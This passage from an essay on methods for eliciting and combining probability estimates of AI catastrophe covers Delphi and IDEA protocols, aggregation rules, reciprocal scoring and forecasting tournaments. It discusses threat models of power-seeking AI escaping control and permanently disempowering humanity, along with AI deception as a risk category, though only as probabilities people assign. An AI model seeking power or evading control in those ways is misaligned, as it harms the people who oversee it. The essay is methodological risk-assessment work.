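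There is also a logical argument for exchanging reasons. The two experts in the earlier example both said 4.8%, but would have reached about 20% by pooling their evidence. If they exchange only numbers, they will see that they agree and stop. Agreement on a number can therefore hide a lot of unshared information, so a panel may need discussion even when its estimates match.

### The IDEA protocol

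The IDEA protocol is a later version of the Delphi method that lets participants talk. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

Each person first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the group discusses them, online or in person, to share evidence, test one another's reasons and check whether everyone has understood the question in the same way. Participants don't have to reach a consensus. Each person then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these second estimates.

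To estimate an uncertain quantity, each person gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first discourages people from fixing on one number and then adding a token margin. People also choose their own confidence level, which is easier than producing a range that has exactly a 90% chance of containing the true value.

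The organiser can then convert the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 10 ransomware groups will use a certain tool, and the expert is 60% confident that the number will be between 5 and 20. To get a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. The new range is 2.5 to 25.

*Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested the four-part question on 79 health experts and ecologists. Their ranges should have contained the true value 80% of the time but did so 68% of the time, which is still overconfident, but much less so than usual. Two of the paper's three studies also included the ordinary three-number question for comparison. The four-part version did better, though its advantage could have been anywhere from tiny to large.

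Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the whole protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to eight groups, which predicted 14 future events and measurements there. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and both individuals and groups improved after discussion, partly because it removed ambiguities in the questions. These results are more encouraging than Dalkey's, perhaps because the participants had different knowledge to share and kept their final estimates private. But with only 14 questions about one reef, it is hard to say how far they generalise.

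The four-part question suits quantities better than one-off probabilities. If an expert is 60% confident that between 5 and 20 groups will use a tool, someone can later count the groups. But no future observation will reveal the "true" chance of extinction, so nobody can check an assessor's 60% confidence that it lies between 0.2% and 3%. The conversion to a 90% range can also give impossible values near zero. With a best guess of 1%, the assessor's range would become −0.2% to 4%. For small risks, an organiser can ask for the limits as a guide to how unsure the assessor is, but shouldn't treat them as a testable range.

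### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The largest use of the Delphi method on AI risk ran from September to November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 214 of 272 experts completed all three rounds. Experts estimated probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

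They did this for two scenarios. The first assumed that companies and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks, and the second assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments, and an AI-written summary. Their own earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

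| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no additional measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races to develop AI | 16.6% | 7% |

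Without additional measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with them, all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

These figures would be much more alarming if "catastrophe" meant extinction. The study counted a risk as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion, would meet the financial threshold. The study acknowledges that these thresholds may not be equally serious and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. For example, if two experts both said 20%, one might have been thinking of an expensive computer worm and the other of a pandemic.

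The 24 probabilities are also hard to combine. If 18 unrelated risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The real figure is probably lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows. The study warns against adding up the probabilities, and its experts never estimated the overall chance. An assessor who checks probabilities for consistency would have wanted to ask the experts whether they believed it was anything close to 85%.

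The study acknowledges that its experts are not tested forecasters. They may also be especially worried about their own specialties, and feedback between rounds doesn't correct for this. When cybersecurity specialists see only the answers of others who claim expertise in cyberattacks, any worry they share looks like independent confirmation.

The choice of raters may affect how a risk ranks. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three top concerns from the full list, but only 20th by average severity among people who knew about it. The two questions differ, so this doesn't show that outsiders exaggerate the risk. Researchers could test whether they do by separating evidence gathering from probability judgment, with both groups reading the same material before giving probabilities.

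The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, particularly for risks without historical precedents. According to the study, the Delphi method reveals such disagreement but doesn't resolve it. That is a reasonable view, and months of argument in the 2022 tournament didn't resolve a similar disagreement either. But with the panel so divided, few of its members may believe the average of 21.5%.

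### Superforecasters as questioners

The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the non-profit SaferAI, reverses the roles in the separated design. Domain experts state the numbers, and generalists, in this case superforecasters, question the experts' reasons.

SaferAI breaks the risk of an AI-aided cyberattack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $32 million.

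Experts estimate how such numbers would change as AI improves. They see a task from a standard test and imagine an AI system that can reliably do that task and all the easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. For example, they might estimate the chance that a criminal group using this system could develop a certain type of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

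The experts follow the IDEA protocol, but they also receive forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters probe their reasoning during the discussion. A model with 20 uncertain factors and five levels of AI ability needs 100 estimates, each with four parts, in two rounds, for a total of 800 numbers per expert. SaferAI says that one model can take up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI has also tried panels simulated by language models.

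When experts make the probability estimates themselves, they can use knowledge that they can't put into words. A superforecaster can then ask them how often similar attacks have succeeded, or why an estimate stays the same when AI gets better. The ransomware experts who overlooked a baseline or gave the same answer for every level of AI made the kind of mistake that a superforecaster could notice without knowing much about ransomware.

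SaferAI also tested whether an expert would catch someone else's mistakes. It sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities with explanations, after falsifying three of the probabilities. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert and three falsified numbers, but it suggests that specialists in a separated design could also help by checking the assessors' estimates of individual steps for technical errors.

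The weakness of SaferAI's arrangement is that a questioner can't overrule anyone, so an overconfident estimate stands if the expert answers every question fluently. Organisers could find out how much this matters by asking the superforecasters to write down their own estimates after the discussion. This would take very little extra work because they would already have heard the evidence. Where outcomes later become known, such as the results of an unpublished trial, organisers could check whether the experts' or the questioners' estimates were closer.

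### Which numbers generalists can handle

Jackson and colleagues report that participants at the workshop on AI risk modelling thought well-calibrated forecasters could compete with specialists on some estimates, but that some doubted this would hold for highly technical and novel ones.

Both views can be right, because a risk model contains several kinds of numbers. Estimating how many criminal groups will attempt an attack next year mostly means reasoning about past frequencies and incentives, which generalists are used to doing. Judging whether a model that passes a certain coding test could also get malware past a hospital's defences is much more technical. An organiser could have generalists estimate the first kind of number and specialists the second, or have both groups estimate both kinds and compare their accuracy where the answers become known.

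But splitting a risk by specialty makes it easy to overlook connections between the steps. Jackson and colleagues note that AI abilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose two steps of an attack each have a 30% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is 9% if they are independent, but 30% if they always succeed or fail together. A risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs that could be related. Experts on different steps therefore need to talk to one another, and someone has to be responsible for the whole chain.

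The workshop's participants also pointed out that experts struggle to give informed judgments without data, and Jackson and colleagues see the heavy use of expert judgment as partly a way to make up for weak tests of AI systems. No form of discussion can replace the missing data. If nobody has measured whether AI helps novices with a laboratory procedure, ten experts and ten superforecasters can still be guessing after a month of exchanging reasons.

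### Who should talk to whom, and when

In a separated design, experts should talk to one another first, while they are writing the dossier. They have the most to exchange at this stage, and since they won't be assigning the probabilities, a dominant speaker can do less damage. They should discuss how the steps of a disaster are connected as well as the evidence on each step.

Experts and assessors should first communicate in writing, after the assessors have read the dossier and privately recorded an estimate. The organiser can send each question, without the assessor's name, to two experts who disagree. All the assessors should get the answers, so that one doesn't learn something important that the others never hear. Experts should answer questions about evidence and mechanisms, but still keep their own probabilities to themselves.

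The assessors can then exchange reasons. Since a majority can pull people toward a wrong answer, it makes sense to circulate the reasons before the numbers, without saying how many people hold each view. The assessors revise their estimates privately, see the group's numbers, and revise again if they want to. This order seems sensible but is untested. An organiser with enough assessors could show half of them the numbers first and check whether that half's estimates end up closer together than the other half's.

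A live discussion should come late and have a narrow purpose, such as clearing up a technical point that written answers have left unclear. The evidence on whether discussion improves estimates is mixed, and the final estimates should be private either way. The organiser should keep the estimates from every stage and note what each assessor learned between stages. Suppose the median rises from 1% to 4% during a meeting. The change may be well founded if someone explained an unfamiliar safety test, but if nobody can name a new fact or argument, the earlier estimate is probably the better one to use.

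## Combining the probabilities and reporting the result

Once the assessors have made their final estimates in private, the organiser has to combine them into a result that readers can use. Suppose five assessors put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. The organiser could reasonably report 2%, 2.6% or 5.7%, depending on the rule used to combine them.

### Three rules and one panel

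The mean is the sum of the *n* probabilities divided by *n*:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

For this panel it is 28.5% / 5, or 5.7%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. (With an even number of assessors, it is halfway between the two middle answers.)

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The organiser converts each probability to odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back:

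*O* = *n*th root of (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)

combined probability = *O* / (1 + *O*)

The panel's odds are about 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is 0.0267, which is a probability of 2.6%. Moving one answer from 0.1% to 1% changes the geometric mean by about the same factor as moving it from 1% to 10%, so very low answers affect it much more than they affect the arithmetic mean.

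| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five assessors | 5.7% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Without the assessor who said 20% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| With one in a billion instead of 0.5% | 5.6% | 2% | 0.12% |

Dropping the most worried assessor lowers the mean from 5.7% to 2.1%. Keeping that person and switching to the median has almost the same effect.

The rule for combining answers mattered even more in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. If we convert all the participants' answers on extinction caused by AI to risks per year and leave out the zeros, the mean is 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. The highest of these is 22 times the lowest, whereas the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. Seven participants answered exactly zero, and including even one of those answers would have made the geometric mean zero.

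### Choosing a rule

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the mean of the assessors' probabilities. Suppose one of five assessors has a sound view of the risk, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell who is who. Each assessor then has a one-in-five chance of being the right one to follow, so the best estimate is the mean.

The mean also keeps related answers consistent. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives each event 33.3%, for a total of 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, and the median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%. An organiser who asks separately about several causes of extinction could have the same problem.

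However, one badly mistaken person can determine the mean. A commenter on the essay imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying.

Other commenters point to Metaculus, a forecasting website where the median and the geometric mean of odds have done better than the mean. The differences are small, though. On about 850 resolved questions, the Brier score was 0.122 for the mean, 0.121 for the median and 0.117 for the geometric mean of odds. Brier scores also barely distinguish between very small probabilities, where the choice of rule matters most for AI risk.

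A government that weighs the cost of a safety measure against expected losses has a good reason to use the mean if it thinks the assessor who said 20% could be right. The median is better for describing what a typical assessor believes, and one careless answer can't move it far. The geometric mean makes sense if very low answers reflect strong evidence, but not if they come from someone typing extra zeros to express confidence. To avoid picking whichever figure looks right, the organiser should choose the main rule before seeing any answers and publish the results from all three.

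### Pushing the combined figure toward 0 or 1

Forecasting teams often make the combined probability more extreme, as the Good Judgment Project did. They usually raise the odds to a power *a* greater than 1, the correction Mandel and Barnes applied to Canadian analysts' forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a version with a single adjustable number and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 people. The best values of *a* for their geopolitical questions were between about 1.2 and 3.9. Applying that range to the panel's 2.6% would give anything from 1.5% to less than one in a million.

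Jonathan Baron and colleagues give two justifications for extremising in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that random errors near the ends of the scale push the mean toward 50%. If three people would all say 1% after careful thought, but one slips to 0.1% and another to 10%, the mean is 3.7%. The median is still 1%, so an organiser can avoid this problem by using the median.

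The other justification applies to all three rules. Sensible forecasters give cautious probabilities because they know they have seen only part of the evidence, while the group has seen more. This is why the two experts who each said 4.8% would have reached about 20% by pooling independent evidence. But *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) points out that identical forecasts may rest on the same evidence or on different evidence, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether to extremise.

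The usual formula can even adjust a forecast in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that a forecast should move away from the base rate rather than from 50%. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days. If two forecasters with independent evidence both say 40%, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds of rain by 6. Combining their evidence gives a probability of 80%, but the usual formula would give less than 40%.

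There is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe to move the combined estimate away from. Suppose two assessors with independent evidence both say 2%. The combined probability should be about 0.4% if they both started from 10%, but about 29% if they both started from 0.1%.

Assessors in a separated design don't have independent evidence, because they have all read the same dossier. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information reduces the need to extremise and can even reverse it. In one of their examples, two analysts estimate how often a type of loan defaults, starting with no idea of the rate. Both see the record of one borrower who defaulted. One analyst also sees another default and says 75%, while the other sees a borrower who repaid and says 50%. Their average of 62.5% counts the shared default twice, so it is higher than the 60% that someone who had seen all three records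 would say.

Even with the same dossier, people can use different parts of it. Satopää and colleagues describe forecasters who read the same articles about Egypt but rely on different facts in them. If one assessor's low estimate rests on laboratory trials and another's on safety tests, someone who used both might give a lower estimate than either. But assessors can also disagree because they started from different views or because one of them misread a table, and neither would justify extremising.

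By this stage the assessors have also exchanged reasons and revised their estimates, so extremising could count some of the evidence twice. Nor are there past AI catastrophes from which to choose *a*. An organiser using the separated design should therefore publish the combined figure without extremising it.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check for decades

Assessors have little financial reason to work hard on a question that won't resolve until 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying them for predicting one another's answers. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

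If you expect the other group to research the question carefully, you do best by doing the same and reporting what you find. But if everyone expects the others to be lazy, they can all win by giving the same lazy answer. In the paper's example, three people forecast pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all reach 500 million through serious modelling, and nobody could gain by switching alone. If the other two know that one of them will always do the serious work, only the third outcome is stable.

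The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers they could check. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the prizes went to people chosen at random. The table shows errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

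| Group | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five estimates | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for people's middle estimates, and slightly worse when the researchers also scored their low and high estimates. Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the method motivates people on short-run questions.

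But the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing to predict the real outcomes. On AI extinction, no group's prize could depend on the outcome, so two groups could agree and both be far from the truth. The test questions would also be resolved in less than a month, and people could look up recent figures for most of them.

The greatest danger is that reciprocal scoring rewards conformity. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster cares both about the truth (with weight *α*) and about the prize (with weight *π*). The best answer to give is a weighted average:

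answer = (*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected answer of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

The model assumes that forecasters have no reason to expect others to differ from them, so their own estimate matches their prediction of the others' estimate, and they do best by answering honestly. But people who follow the AI debate know that others disagree. Suppose an assessor believes the risk is 10%, expects the other group's median to be 1%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. The assessor's best answer is 3.25% rather than the 10% they believe.

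Karger, Monrad and colleagues recognise a similar problem with private information. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. They recommend large teams, because if each person has a 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. A shared dossier helps in the same way, but not when an assessor has understood an argument that most of the others will get wrong.

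Karger and colleagues later proposed similar scoring for existential risk, including for judging explanations and the value of questions. An organiser could reduce the pressure to conform by asking each assessor for their own probability as well as a prediction of the other group's median, and awarding the prize based only on the prediction. The published estimate should use only the assessors' own probabilities. If the two numbers differ a lot for many assessors, the organiser also learns that asking only for the prediction would have hidden real disagreement.

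### What a published estimate should contain

A median of 2% could come from a panel that agreed almost perfectly or from one whose answers ranged from 0.5% to 20%. Readers need enough detail to tell the difference and to decide how much to trust the figure.

| What to publish | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Every assessor's estimate, without names | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% | Readers can see a fortyfold disagreement that the median hides |
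| The domain experts' own estimates, listed separately | 1%, 3%, 10%, 15% | Readers can see whether the assessors rejected the experts' view |
| The reasons for high and low estimates | "Defences would probably stop an attack" | Specialists can look for technical mistakes |
| The dossier and its date | Evidence up to 1 March | Readers can check what is missing or out of date |
| The combining rule | Median, chosen in advance | Readers can try another rule |
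| Events that would change the estimate | A specific safety test fails | Readers can update the figure later |

The organiser should release the experts' private estimates only after the assessors have finished. If parts of a dossier on biological weapons are too dangerous to publish, the organiser can show them to a few outside reviewers and tell readers what kind of material is missing.

Interviews like those McCaslin and colleagues conducted can identify events that would change the estimate. For each event, the report should give the probability if it happens and the probability if it doesn't. Suppose the estimate is 2%, and assessors see a 10% chance of a warning sign that would raise it to 11%. For the numbers to be consistent, the estimate has to fall to 1% if the sign doesn't appear, because 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. If the assessors say the estimate would stay at 2% without the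 sign, at least one of their numbers is wrong.

### The argument that these probabilities are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such figures, however carefully combined. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI extinction.

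Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no comparable records for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor find the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, useless for judging whether people could lose control of superintelligent AI. One reply is to divide the risk into steps, because records exist for some of them, such as how often attackers succeed. This works better for misuse than for loss of control, where people disagree most about the step that has no precedent.

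Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of records of past events. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI risk depends on technology and politics, which no comparable theory seems to describe, and a better dossier wouldn't provide one.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at close to zero. Such disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single figure. But a government that does nothing because it considers the risk negligible is also judging its probability, even if it never states a number.

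Narayanan and Kapoor argue, as does Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is no evidence of skill at estimating extinction risk. If they are right, such a record doesn't justify trusting an extinction estimate that comes without an explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that scores can't be used to identify people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know every event's true probability, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart by Brier score.

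This overstates the difficulty, because the imaginary events have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and only one in a hundred is rare enough to reveal the fault. An organiser could instead ask only about rare events. If none of about 330 such events occurred, the result would favour a true rate of 0.1% over a forecaster's 1% by 20 to 1, by the earlier calculation for seed questions. That is still many questions, but far fewer than a trillion. It is much harder to show that someone who judges rare floods or bank failures well can also judge the risk of extinction from AI.

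Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasters overlap with communities that worry about existential risk. They add that logarithmic scoring encourages unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range, because it heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that happens. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the best answer under such a rule is the mean of the range. If a forecaster thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the mean is about 0.5%, which is also the right number for calculating expected losses.

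They leave possible underestimation aside because they think people who want restrictions have to prove their case. This is hard to accept as a way of estimating the risk, since generalists have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress. It is more reasonable as a rule for policy, but the amount of proof required should depend on how costly the policy is.

They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asks whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Published estimates can help with both tests. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1%. All five assessors in the example panel would support it, so their disagreement wouldn't affect the decision. If the measure is worth adopting only above 3%, the mean is above the threshold, but the median and the geometric mean are below it, and only two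 of the five assessors would support the measure. A government that adopted it because of the mean would be relying almost entirely on the assessor who said 20%.

### Better justification or just more precision

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts to come with a clear explanation of the process and the evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing one. The separated design meets part of their demand, because a published dossier and written reasons would provide that explanation. Choosing assessors by their track records would also make the result depend less on which researchers answer a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor trust trained forecasters more than domain experts, although contests between the two have had mixed results.

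But the design can't supply a reference class or a theory, and it can't show that the assessors are good at judging the risk of extinction. It could also make a guess seem more authoritative. "Tested forecasters put the risk at 2.6%" sounds much more scientific than "AI researchers said about 5%", even if the evidence can't distinguish 2.6% from 0.5%.

An organiser can check whether the reported precision is justified by giving the same dossier to a second panel, chosen in the same way and kept apart from the first. If the two medians are 2% and 0.3%, the decimal place in a reported figure such as 2.6% is meaningless, and the organiser should publish both results instead of averaging them. Close agreement would show only that the procedure gives repeatable answers, because the same dossier could have misled both panels.

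## Studies that brought experts and generalist forecasters together on AI risk

Researchers have compared experts' and generalists' estimates of AI risk several times since 2022. One project came close to separating evidence gathering from probability judgment. An expert wrote the case for worrying about AI, and superforecasters assigned the probabilities.

### Superforecasters judge one expert's argument

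In the report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six gives the overall risk. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review the report and judge the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives both sets of estimates.

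| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, multiplied so far | Superforecasters, multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
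| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe: that outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment. The two cumulative probabilities are still close once high-impact failures are included, at 14% and 10%. Most of the disagreement is about what would follow a trillion-dollar failure. Carlsmith put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 40%, while the superforecasters put it at 5%, presumably because they expected people to regain control.

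Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a matter of ethics, because it depends on how bad a world run by AI would be. A good forecasting record doesn't qualify someone to answer that. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's 95% for this premise instead of their own 40%, their total would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%. An organiser should therefore settle such questions in the definition of the event.

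The superforecasters' median estimates for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when Good Judgment asked for the overall probability directly. Part of this fivefold gap could come from multiplying medians. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of high-impact failures and disempowerment. One says 10% and 80%, another says 80% and 10%, and the third says 10% for both. Their products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%, which matches only the person who doubted both premises.

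When people estimate the probability of each premise, they may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, it must be powerful and hard to control, which makes disempowerment more likely than it seems today. Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimate differed from the product of their estimates for the individual premises. An organiser could go further by showing each assessor both numbers and asking them to change one.

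In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that AGI, if it arrived by then, would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these answers imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, which is compatible with their estimate of 1% by 2070 if more than half of the risk comes after 2070. It is harder to explain why they gave AGI only half the probability they gave the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith leaves open whether the difference justifies the gap. Depending on the question and the deadline, the same superforecasters' estimate of the risk could be quoted as 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%.

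### Why Carlsmith hardly moved

Carlsmith lowered the original estimate only a little. Carlsmith didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their numbers alone, especially on long-run questions. Carlsmith had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people gave lower estimates.

This last reason is partly sound, since someone who expects a low number learns little from getting one. But Carlsmith admits that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have been a reason to worry more, so lower ones must be a reason to worry at least somewhat less.

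Carlsmith also suspects that good forecasters' biggest advantage may be in how they weigh each consideration, which is hard to argue about in writing. If so, unspoken knowledge is a problem for both groups in the separated design, because generalists can't fully explain their judgments either. An expert who rejects the generalists' numbers because their reasons look thin may be disregarding the skill the organiser recruited the generalists for.

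The project was only a rough trial of the separated design. The superforecasters read one worried author's case for AI risk, which included probabilities that could anchor their own. Some of the superforecasters had expertise in AI, so the panel wasn't purely generalist. No comparable group gave estimates without reading the case, so nobody can tell what difference reading it made.

The superforecasters' estimates can be partly compared with those of specialists. Twelve earlier reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, had answered a very similar survey about the same report. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 2.75%, less than three times the superforecasters' 1%. Reading the same argument may bring experts and generalists closer together, but with a range that wide, the median depends heavily on which reviewers were included.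 If two people with high estimates had replaced the two reviewers with the lowest estimates, the median would have been 10.5%.

### The tournament's long-run forecasts

The 2022 tournament mixed experts and generalist forecasters instead of dividing the work between them. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised to team up superforecasters with subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

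Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of generalist forecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. Besides the rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasons, they could earn money for predicting what other participants would say.

At the end of the tournament, the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

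Knowledge of AI can't explain the whole gap. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the difference probably comes from broader views about how fragile humanity is. The organisers describe experts and superforecasters as closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost the same as for AI. A commenter on the announcement noted that the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55% and the superforecasters' 0.074%, which is a ratio of 7.4.

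Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. The organisers are testing whether accuracy on such predictions is an early sign of reliability on long-run questions. But people with typical views can predict others' answers well by assuming that everyone thinks as they do, so the result may show only that high estimates were unusual. Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how worried the other participants were.

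Karger and colleagues think the participants looked for support for what they already believed instead of weighing the evidence neutrally, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the near future.

Several participants blamed the format. One wrote that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten, and that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls to discuss disagreements in depth, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject, which would make them harder to persuade.

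### Eight weeks between 22 people

The institute tried to remove some of these obstacles in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical side consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. The worried side consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

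The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on AI risk, along with related material. The two sides argued on a forum, and pairs of opponents met by video every two weeks. In each call, they had to summarise the other person's view before suggesting cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

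The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%, so the two ranges still didn't overlap. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

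Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | What the study found |
|---|---|
| The two sides hadn't engaged or didn't understand each other | Moderate evidence against it |
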